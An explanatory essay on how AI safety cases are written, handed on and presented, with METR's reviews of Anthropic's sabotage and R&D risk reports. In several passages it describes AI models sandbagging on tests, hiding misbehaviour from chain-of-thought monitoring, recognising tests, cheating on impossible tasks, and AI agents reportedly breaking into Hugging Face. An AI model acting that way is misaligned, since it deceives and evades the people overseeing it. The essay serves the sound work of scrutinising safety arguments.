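# Presenting and defending AI safety cases written by other teams

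## What a safety case is, and who writes, presents and judges it

In a safety case, the developer or operator of a system argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use it safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power, aviation and the railways. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024 the idea has spread to the handful of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

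The people who build a safety case for an AI model are mostly researchers, but those who explain it to a regulator, a legislative committee or the press are often executives, lawyers or policy staff who did none of the testing or writing. Outsiders learn about the case from the presenter's version, so it matters how much of the original reasoning that version keeps. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for AI safety cases. The indirect evidence comes from published cases that outsiders have tried to check, experiments on how people pass on arguments and caveats, and inquiries into failures in older industries.

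### The parts of a case, and an invented example

A safety case includes an argument for why the test results give enough reason to think a system is safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), this argument distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results or a list of good practices that the developer followed. Until the argument is convincing, the reader should assume that the system is not safe. Safety cases spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics concluded that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system.

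A hypothetical example illustrates the vocabulary. A developer wants to release a model, M, in a deployment, D, where paying customers use M through the developer's own interface with a fixed set of tools. The developer claims that M cannot carry out a multi-day network intrusion unaided in D. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. The evidence is a test in which M attempted 40 such intrusions on practice networks and succeeded in none.

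The argument connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that bridges the gap from what we know or assume to the claim. Here the argument would be roughly that the practice networks are no harder to break into than real ones, and M had every advantage in the test that a customer could give it, so a model that fails in the test would also fail in D.

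That argument leans on three assumptions, which the developer takes as true without proving them in the case:

- The testers used strong prompting and tools.
- Customers in D get the same tools as the testers had.
- Nobody fine-tunes M later, that is, trains the finished model further on new examples.

All three are load-bearing, in the sense that the developer can no longer draw the conclusion if one of them fails.

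A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes defeaters as hypothetical claims that, if true, would undercut the evidence. For M, one defeater is that the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. Another is that some customer connects M to attack software that the testers never tried. A careful author writes down such doubts and answers them, or admits that there is no answer yet.

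Now the number. Suppose M succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of 40 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^40. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 0.072. So the test rules out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 7% per attempt on those tasks. (The usual shortcut, three divided by the number of attempts, gives 7.5%.)

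This is weaker than "0 out of 40" sounds. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries on average would still fail all 40 attempts about 45% of the time, and in a hundred attempts it would have an 87% chance of at least one intrusion. The bound also covers only tasks like the ones in the test. If the 40 attempts were ten tries at each of four networks, the developer has learned a fair amount about those four networks and much less about networks in general.

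The word "cannot" in the claim therefore rests mostly on the argument and only a little on the count. A claim about harm depends even more on the argument. In their sketch of what a full case might contain, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. A test with 40 attempts cannot come close to showing, on its own, that a risk is that low.

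The assumptions need the same care. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because prompting and tools keep improving. Buhl and colleagues say the developer should state which later changes the case already covers and which ones call for a new case. Their sketch covers a year of improvements in prompting and tooling, plus a certain amount of extra training, and requires a new case for anything beyond that. The case for M makes no such allowance, so its third assumption would fail after a single fine-tuning run.

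M's case is an inability argument, a claim that the system is safe enough because it isn't capable of the harm. Buhl and colleagues list three other strategies. A developer can argue that control measures would stop the system from doing harm (control), that the system could do harm but reliably doesn't (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have vouched for it (deference). They expected developers to use inability arguments first and those arguments to stop working as models grow more capable. They judged the methods behind the other three much less established. If they are right, frontier safety cases won't get much easier to explain to an outsider than this invented one.

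### Two ways of drawing the argument

Authors often draw a safety case as a diagram, using one of two common notations. In Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), the top claim splits into subclaims until each one rests on evidence, and an argument node on every link explains why the things below it are enough. M's case would have one claim, one argument and one evidence box for the 40 attempts. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has goals where CAE has claims, strategies that explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and solutions that point to the evidence. It also has separate symbols for context and assumptions, so deployment D and the three assumptions about M would each appear in the diagram. In CAE, "argument" means the justification on a single link, while Buhl and colleagues, following GSN, use it for the whole structure of claims that leads up to the objective, so people from different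 traditions can misunderstand each other when they use the word.

A diagram can leave out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues examined a published CAE framework for a cyber inability case and found evidence attached directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Someone who inherits a diagram like that can point to the test but has to guess why its author thought the test was enough. The field also hasn't settled on a notation. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the choice among the open problems, and many real documents are plain prose.

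### From the test log to the hearing

A safety case goes through several handoffs between the people who ran the tests and the outsiders who finally judge it. Most handoffs produce a derived document, which is a summary, filing, briefing or testimony that relies on the case but doesn't contain all of it. For model M, the route might look like this.

| From | To | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
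| Evaluation and safety researchers | Report editors | Test logs, notes and draft arguments, which the editors turn into the safety case |
| Report editors | Internal reviewers | The full case; the reviewers reply with a written review |
| Internal reviewers | Executives | A recommendation and a short summary |
| Executives | Legal and policy staff | The decision and a written justification for it |
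| Legal and policy staff | Regulator or auditor | A regulatory filing; an auditor may also get parts of the case itself |
| Executives and policy staff | Legislature and public | Briefings, testimony and the system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards |

Real companies merge some of these steps and repeat others. The published descriptions of the process are also simpler than the table. Buhl and colleagues describe a developer who produces the case, an internal or external party who reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator. In the AI Security Institute's similar version, a writer sends the case to a red team (people whose job is to attack it). The red team and the decision-maker can each reject the case and send comments back to the writer, so a reviewer's question reaches the person who can answer it. Neither process has a separate step for a presenter,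 though, so a senator's question has to be answered by whoever is at the hearing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been unusually open about the early handoffs. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two internal reviewers. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was brought in as an outside reviewer. The text went through several rounds of revision with both review teams, who saw evidence that the published report leaves out, so its readers have less to go on than the reviewers did.

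At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, more of the public record concerns the later handoffs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. For models under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions are useful to a presenter because they are close to a list of the assumptions the safety case depends on.

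The results then go into a report, known as a Safety and Security Model Report under European rules and a Transparency Report under Californian law. OpenAI also publishes details in system cards. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and another, in Ireland, is responsible for complying with the European code. In the framework, OpenAI assigns these duties to companies but does not specify which person would answer a regulator's technical question about a Model Report.

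Auditors stand somewhere between a reviewer and the public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised them technical documentation and conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work. Transluce, a research group, is to receive safety case documentation. Apollo Research, which will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, published its terms. It may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that.

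In this handoff, an author can explain to the auditor in conversation why 40 attempts seemed like enough, but the auditor may not pass the explanation on. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that the assessors get no access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to some of the staff. A court may soon ask for explanations too. California sued OpenAI that same month over what its attorney general described as a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, including one in July in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

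### Which developers use safety cases in late 2026

Which companies have published safety cases depends somewhat on what counts as one. Anthropic publishes risk reports. Bowman and colleagues chose that name because they thought "safety case" might imply that Anthropic was arguing it had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, when they wanted to set out whatever level they found. A risk report can still serve as a safety case without the diagrams, as long as it contains the argument. Google DeepMind has published an inability case, and Feakins and colleagues note that both companies include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

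Judging by its announcements, OpenAI has moved fastest on safety cases in recent months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, offered some early guidelines, called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported OpenAI's statement that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

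It's unclear from the announcements how to interpret the speed. The framework may have come together quickly, or an approved safety case for a research job may be a much more modest document than the ones OpenAI had in mind in September, when it compared itself with aviation and nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute said bluntly that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

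Feakins and colleagues object instead that AI developers start their safety cases too late. An aircraft maker's case rests on design decisions that engineers made and recorded over years, with testing as one step among many. The AI cases they surveyed are mostly arguments, made once the model exists, that tests found nothing bad enough to stop its release. If they are right, a presenter who wants to know why the developer built the model one way and not another won't find the reason in the case, and will have to ask someone who was involved.

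## Why reasoning can be lost when a case changes hands

A presenter can repeat the conclusion of a safety case word for word and still know very little about the case. The reasoning has survived the handoff only if the presenter can do four things:

1. State the claim with its limits.
2. Name the load-bearing evidence.
3. Say what would overturn the conclusion.
4. Answer a new question as the author would.

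In the invented case for model M, M failed all 40 of its attempts to break into practice networks. A presenter who passes the test would say that M's success rate on similar tasks is probably below about 7%. She would cite the 40 failures and the evidence that the practice networks are no harder to break into than real ones. She would add that the conclusion would no longer hold if M failed on purpose, if customers get better tools than the testers had, or if somebody fine-tunes M. If a committee member then asked whether two copies of M working together could break into a network, she would give the same answer as the author, that nobody tried it and the case doesn't cover it.

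A good briefing sheet can get a presenter through everything except the new question, because the person who wrote the sheet didn't foresee it.

A presenter vouches for a case when she tells the committee that the company's researchers are excellent and looked into the question carefully. She is passing on her trust in the author, which may be well founded and gives the committee some evidence. But the committee can't examine the argument, and the presenter has no way of noticing if the author made a mistake.

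Survival doesn't make the reasoning sound, either. Someone who answers exactly as the author would will also repeat the author's errors.

### Naur's argument about programmers

The best-known argument that documents can't record everything their authors know comes from software. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) claimed that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

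Naur starts from the fact that programs have to change because the activities they serve change. Programmers therefore need to know both how a program runs and how to alter it well. Naur describes this knowledge as a "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person has a theory of an activity if she can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can say which part of the world each piece of the text corresponds to and why each piece is the way it is. They can also see how to change the program to meet a new demand.

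Naur argues that programmers can't write all this down because fitting in a new demand means seeing that it resembles something the program already does, and people can't reduce that kind of resemblance to rules. He compares it to recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. Justifications have the same limit, because a programmer can cite a design rule, but deciding that it applies also takes judgement. Naur concludes that it is "strictly impossible" for a new team to recover the theory from the documentation alone. Newcomers have to work alongside people who already have it.

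His evidence is two cases he had seen or heard about from people involved. In one, a group had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and a second group set out to extend it with the help of the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and the right to ask the first group for advice. In several of its main proposals, the second group still overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

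The other case is a factory monitoring system with around 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. The groups who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers could solve easily.

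These are anecdotes, and in the compiler case the people who judged the newcomers' proposals had their own design at stake. Neither story supports a claim as strong as "strictly impossible". The second compiler group had the relevant information and didn't use it, and Naur traces the site operators' trouble to their poor understanding of existing documentation. The cases suggest that readers get much less out of documents than the writers put in, but they don't show that some of the knowledge could never be written down. Barn and Clark later defended Naur's view for modern software engineering, which they thought concentrated too much on methods, notations and artifacts such as models.

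### Whether the argument carries over to safety cases

Code can run even if nobody has recorded the reasons behind it, but a safety case consists largely of reasons. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, treats communication as the main purpose of an assurance case, the broader category that includes safety cases. According to SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a case should communicate known deficiencies, assumptions about how people will use the system, past design decisions and their trade-offs, and the limits within which the case is valid. An author who supplied all of this would answer many of the "why" questions that Naur thought documents leave open.

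The judgement of resemblance is harder to hand over. Suppose a customer connects M to a scanning tool released after the tests, and someone asks whether it is close enough to the tools the testers used. The author can list those tools in the case and even explain which of their features mattered, but the presenter may still have to guess at an answer the author would see at once. The claim that the practice networks are no harder than real ones is also difficult to hand over, because it rests on somebody's experience of real networks, and the case can include only the judgement and a few of the reasons for it.

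So Naur's argument seems to apply to safety cases in a weaker form. A document can record the claim, the evidence and the known defeaters. It is least useful for answering new questions, which will keep coming up as developers change their models and tools.

### What authors forget to write

Explicit arguments also fail simply because their authors leave things out. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) credits the safety-case researcher Tim Kelly with pointing out in 2007 that authors may assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. Most reviewers know less, so they get confused.

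SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018), the reference document for Goal Structuring Notation, gives the same warning, with an example of such a gap. An author claims that an industrial press is acceptably safe because a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The connection is obvious to the author, but a reader needs to be told that the machinery could catch an operator's hands and that the cage deals with that hazard. Readers also have to supply the missing step in the published cyber case mentioned earlier, where Feakins and colleagues found evidence attached straight to a claim of no risk.

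People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and overestimate how much of it others know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. It makes such gaps difficult for an author to repair alone, because when she rereads her text she fills in the missing step from memory. Somebody else has to try to follow the argument. For a case written in prose, SCSC suggests that the reviewer redraw the argument as a diagram, and calls this an "acid test" of whether the reviewer has understood it. A presenter could do the same before a hearing, although redrawing an argument is easier than answering a question about something the author never considered.

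### How "0 out of 40" becomes "cannot"

A careful finding can lose its qualifications a few words at a time, as in this invented chain from the case for M, where each person shortens the sentence they received.

| Who is speaking | The finding as they put it | What has just gone |
|---|---|---|
| Author | "In our tests M failed all 40 attempts at multi-day intrusions on practice networks. That puts its success rate on such tasks below about 7%, at 95% confidence, as long as our prompting and tools were strong, customers get the same tools and nobody fine-tunes M." | Nothing yet |
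| Report editor | "In our tests M failed all 40 attempts at multi-day intrusions on practice networks. That puts its success rate on such tasks below about 7%, at 95% confidence." | Dependence on assumptions |
| Executive | "In our tests M was unable to carry out multi-day intrusions on practice networks." | Strength: the number of attempts and the bound |
| Policy staff | "Our tests found that M is unable to break into networks." | Scope: the length of the task and the practice setting |
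| Witness at a hearing | "M cannot break into networks." | Source of the evidence |

Nobody in the chain means to mislead. The editor's version presents a conditional result as an unconditional fact about M, though the cut looks harmless. The executive replaces "failed" with "unable", although a model that occasionally succeeds could still fail all 40 attempts. The final listener can't tell that the company ran the test itself, and so can't discount the result for that reason.

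The author is partly to blame, because the top claim of the case was that M "cannot" carry out a multi-day intrusion unaided in its deployment. A presenter who reads out only that claim is repeating the author's own strong wording. SCSC warns that oversimplified claims are a particular danger at the top of an argument, and gives the example of claiming that "all hazards have been mitigated" when only the major ones have.

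Suppose the committee then asks whether the answer would still hold if a customer fine-tuned M on records of past attacks. The author would say the safety case no longer applies. The witness, who has only the last line of the table, would probably say that M cannot break into networks. She could have answered correctly if every version had kept the words "as long as nobody fine-tunes M".

The order of the losses is invented too, and it takes experiments on retelling to find out what people really drop.

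### How quickly small losses add up

Suppose a case rests on ten assumptions and goes through three handoffs, and each assumption independently has a 0.9 chance of surviving each handoff. An assumption survives all three with probability 0.9^3, or 0.729, so on average about 7.3 of the ten reach the presenter. The chance that all ten do is 0.729^10, or about 4%.

If the conclusion depends on all ten assumptions, the presenter will nearly always be missing at least one of them. After six handoffs, as in the longer route for M, an average of 5.3 assumptions would remain, and the chance of keeping all ten would be 0.2%. Even M's own three assumptions would all survive three handoffs only about 39% of the time. For a 90% chance of keeping all ten over three handoffs, each assumption would need about a 99.6% chance of surviving each handoff.

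The 0.9 is made up, and the calculation treats the losses as independent, which they surely aren't. Assumptions tend to sit together in one paragraph or table, which an editor may keep whole or, if short of space, cut entirely. In the extreme case, each handoff either keeps all ten assumptions or loses them all. The average is still 7.3, but the presenter gets all ten about 73% of the time and none of them about 27% of the time. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a presenter is fully prepared.

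Losses may also depend on the previous handoff. An assumption that one busy editor kept is probably short or striking, so the next person is likely to keep it too, and losses would slow after the first cut. Some lost assumptions can be restored, as when a reviewer notices a gap and asks the author about it. The arithmetic leaves out both effects. It also counts an assumption as surviving if the words are still on the page, even if the presenter couldn't explain why they matter.

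### When the author is the problem

The discussion so far has treated the author's understanding as something to protect. Some critics of safety cases worry more about flaws in that understanding, especially confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember whatever supports what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that certification should therefore focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe. SCSC quotes her with some sympathy and observes that authors often collect and analyse only the evidence in favour. An author who has spent years on a case may dismiss a rise in failures because it contradicts an earlier calculation.

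SCSC only partly agrees with Leveson. A search for danger alone could be biased in the other direction, so it proposes that authors argue both for and against the system's safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, reporting in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

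If the critics are right, a handoff can help. A newcomer learning the case for M will ask why there were 40 attempts and why the testers chose those networks. If the answer is that the team ran out of time, she has found a gap in the case. She also benefits from not having the curse of knowledge, because she can't fill in missing steps from memory.

There are reasons to doubt that this happens often. Naur's newcomers made the compiler worse, at least in the opinion of its original authors. According to SCSC, the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe, which suggests that close knowledge can lead people to doubt a system's safety as well as believe in it. A presenter also differs from most newcomers because her job is to get the case accepted. To find gaps and act on them, she needs time with the author and permission to report problems, and someone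 who gets the slides the night before a hearing has neither.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that the task of writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company, which very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case and would want the case to make it look as good as possible. He would rather companies publish risk reports that collect the important evidence and set out the strongest arguments on both sides, though he admits that a company could still press the writers to play down their concerns.

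A reader who commented on the Redwood Research post doubted that the label would change much, because writers who keep quiet about extreme dangers in a safety case would probably do the same in a document with a different name. Feakins and colleagues, who want developers to build up the case throughout development, object instead that Greenblatt's criticism fits "paper safety", where the case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. They think AI safety cases are in danger of becoming that.

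Greenblatt also addresses a more political objection. It holds that the burden of proof lies with developers, so a company that can't argue for safety shouldn't go ahead. On this view, a risk report could make it too easy to proceed, because evidence will be thin, companies can avoid looking for more, and "no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like permission. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out how bad they are wouldn't be enough to make anyone act. He also thinks this emphasis would make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger.

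This dispute matters for handoffs because a doubt the author never wrote down can't reach the presenter, however carefully others copy the text. The kind of risk report Greenblatt wants should help a presenter say what would overturn the conclusion. It might help her less in stating the claim, since he would accept a report that makes no specific claim about the level of risk, leaving her to draw the conclusion herself. He does suggest that developers could include a safety case in the risk report and have it criticised there, which would give her both the claim and the objections to it.

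## What reviewers with inside access found in Anthropic's risk reports

Readers of a published safety case usually can't tell what was left out, because they have nothing to compare it with. For three of Anthropic's risk reports, METR's staff read unpublished material, questioned the company about it and publicly described where the argument didn't match the evidence. Although they weren't studying handoffs, their reviews contain a few signs that individual facts changed between their source and the published sentence. These signs are the closest thing to a direct observation of such changes on the public record.

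METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later Claude Opus 4.6. In the two reports under review, Anthropic assessed sabotage, meaning a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers one part of a broader February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D).

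| | October 2025 review | March 2026 review | May 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated R&D by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Dates | Began 20 August, published 28 October | Began 11 February, published 12 March | Began 6 March, published 8 May |
| Inside access | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, some internal monitoring results, an internal review |
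| Anthropic's say over publication | Checked the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Verdict | Agreed that the risk is very low and found the evidence sufficient | Agreed that the risk is very low but not negligible; found several subclaims weak | Agreed that the risk is very low; found the report's evidence inadequate |

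The veto is a reason to be cautious about both 2026 reviews. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. All three reviews also concern one developer, which invited the scrutiny, so they can show that certain kinds of error happen but not how common those errors are at companies that don't invite reviewers.

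Anthropic also had the 2025 report reviewed internally. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team's job includes reviewing the company's own safety arguments, and Bowman and colleagues named Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the report's internal reviewers. Anthropic gave METR the team's draft review near the start of the process, so METR began with objections from people who knew the company well. METR doesn't explain in its reviews which problems the internal reviewers had already found, so it's hard to know how much METR added.

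### The assurance checklist

For the 2025 report, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a reviewer asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. METR chose assumptions that it expected its own judgement of the case to depend on. It had tried the method earlier that summer with OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test results weren't misleading.

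Anthropic's checklist had ten assumptions, many of them about things that didn't happen, which a reader can't check from a report. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be, which covers facts the reviewers wouldn't have known to ask about.

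Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked the company to make the document available to its employees so that anyone who knew of an error could object. The questions are public, but the answers are confidential.

For the invented model M, a reviewer could turn the three assumptions about prompting, tools and fine-tuning into checklist questions in a few minutes once somebody had identified them. A presenter could learn a good deal from the answers.

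After reading Anthropic's written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, because written answers can be wrong or written to please. Such employees could contradict the answers without knowing it, whereas anyone who had read them might just repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let the reviewers contact volunteers and other staff privately.

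The interviews were a good idea, but only one had taken place by the time of publication. The reviewers noticed no substantial inconsistencies between what this person believed and what the company had written. That is only slightly reassuring. If a fifth of the knowledgeable staff would have contradicted one of the answers, interviewing one of them at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

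### How "negligible" stopped being the answer

One answer on the checklist changed during the review. It concerned the assumption that Anthropic had not directly rewarded or penalised the model for what its chain of thought looked like. The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model like Opus 4 writes out before it answers, and developers check it, themselves or with software, for signs that the model is misbehaving. But if a developer penalises a model in training for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it and still cheat.

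Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published an account of this in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

This matters to the argument because Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The reviewers thought that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever stating it, particularly after training pressure of this kind, and they listed this as a significant issue. They still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

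The mistake came from inside the company that trained the model, before any presenter was involved. An executive who defended the case in September 2025 would have been wrong on this point even if she remembered the draft perfectly, and she'd have had no way of knowing. It's less clear whether this was a failed handoff. The person who filled in the checklist may have had bad information from the people who ran the training, or perhaps nobody had looked closely enough yet. METR doesn't say who answered. The wrong answer on the checklist was corrected after a follow-up question specific enough that somebody had to go and check.

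*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, raised the same subject a year later. Its contents list has an entry about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### What Anthropic could repair by rewriting

An early draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without changing the report's key conclusion, and critical if it would change that conclusion. None of the three reviews lists a critical issue.

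The number of issues fell from 23 to 12, but some of the 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original issues are gone. Anthropic dealt with some of them by rewriting the report and others in conversation or in separate written answers. Readers of the published report may therefore not see the explanations that satisfied the reviewers.

Two of the remaining issues would make the case harder to present. Anthropic gave three reasons for believing that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning, and METR couldn't tell which of them mattered most. It wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The reviewers rated this issue as minor, but it matters more to a presenter, who has to be able to say what would overturn the conclusion. Anthropic had also rated how complex a model's actions would need to be for each kind of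 sabotage, without explaining how it had arrived at some of the ratings. The reviewers couldn't find that reasoning in the text, even though they had the unredacted version and could contact Anthropic directly.

The March 2026 review shows more clearly what rewriting can do, because METR reviewed the report both before and after it was revised. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then reviewed the revision separately and listed everything it had removed. The review of the February version contains 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the revision resolved 2 of the significant issues and 6 of the minor ones.

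Several of the deleted issues were missing steps in the argument. For example, Anthropic had written that poisoned training data "would struggle to compete with ordinary training", and METR objected that the reasoning wasn't spelled out and that the statement wasn't obviously true. Another passage combined two claims, that people would notice if a harmful idea spread widely among copies of the model, and that failing to notice wouldn't be catastrophic. The reviewers couldn't tell how much the argument depended on each claim. These look like the gaps Tim Kelly warned about, where authors assume that reviewers share their knowledge. Anthropic fixed them within a week, while the authors were still available, but someone who inherits the report a year later may have nobody to ask.

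Most of the issues that remained after the revision needed new work, not just editing. For example, METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial tests, and thought Anthropic should measure how often it did so and how its behaviour changed when it did.

One remaining issue is a missing assumption. In 2025 Anthropic stated that its conclusion relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards and give the model more opportunities for sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report, less than four months later, had no such statement. METR wanted it restored, because without that assumption the argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker. Anthropic may have had a reason for leaving it out, but the review doesn't give one. If a senator told a presenter who knew only the newer report that a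 rival had started using Claude for its research, the presenter would have had no warning that this affected the case.

Anthropic left some information out of its report, and METR marked three issues as resolved by private correspondence. In one, Anthropic had dismissed a test's results as unreliable without giving the score. It told the reviewers that the score was low and added information to the revised report. The list of changes has no similar entry for the other two issues, which were why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks.

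Anthropic also privately admitted methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. A presenter who had only the reported score would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

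### One survey in five documents

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that those tests could no longer rule much out. METR explains that Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could automate AI research. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model as an agent).

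| Document | The result as described there |
|---|---|
| Staff survey | 11 people chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)"; 5 gave other answers |
| System card for Opus 4.6 | Of those 5, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible |
| Sabotage report, 11 February version | "0 of 16 participants believed" that the model could be made into such a replacement |
| February 2026 Risk Report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |
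| METR's correction, May 2026 | After follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and 1 never answered directly |

Between the survey and the risk report, Anthropic directly messaged the five people whose answers implied more risk. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's interpretation may well be right, but the risk report counted it as one of sixteen negative answers. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

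In a smaller change, the risk report left out the word "modest" from the survey question, which had allowed for "modest" improvements in scaffolding. Without that word, the staff appear to have ruled out more than they did. A similar loss occurs in the invented chain for M, where an editor drops a condition because the sentence reads better without it.

The follow-up matters more than either slip. Five out of sixteen is nearly a third of the sample, and Anthropic checked for misunderstandings only among people who had given worrying answers. Anyone who ticked "unlikely" because they had imagined too hard a threshold got no message. Correcting only the worrying answers makes the overall result less worrying, even if every correction is honest. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

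The outside reviewers also got this wrong at first. In March, METR objected that the "0 of 16" figure overstated the result, but wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. By then it had the unredacted report and had asked more than two dozen questions about it. It learned about the missing answer only during the later review, when Anthropic shared details of the follow-up. METR already doubted the figure, but it would have needed the survey records to catch this error, and it had only a description of them.

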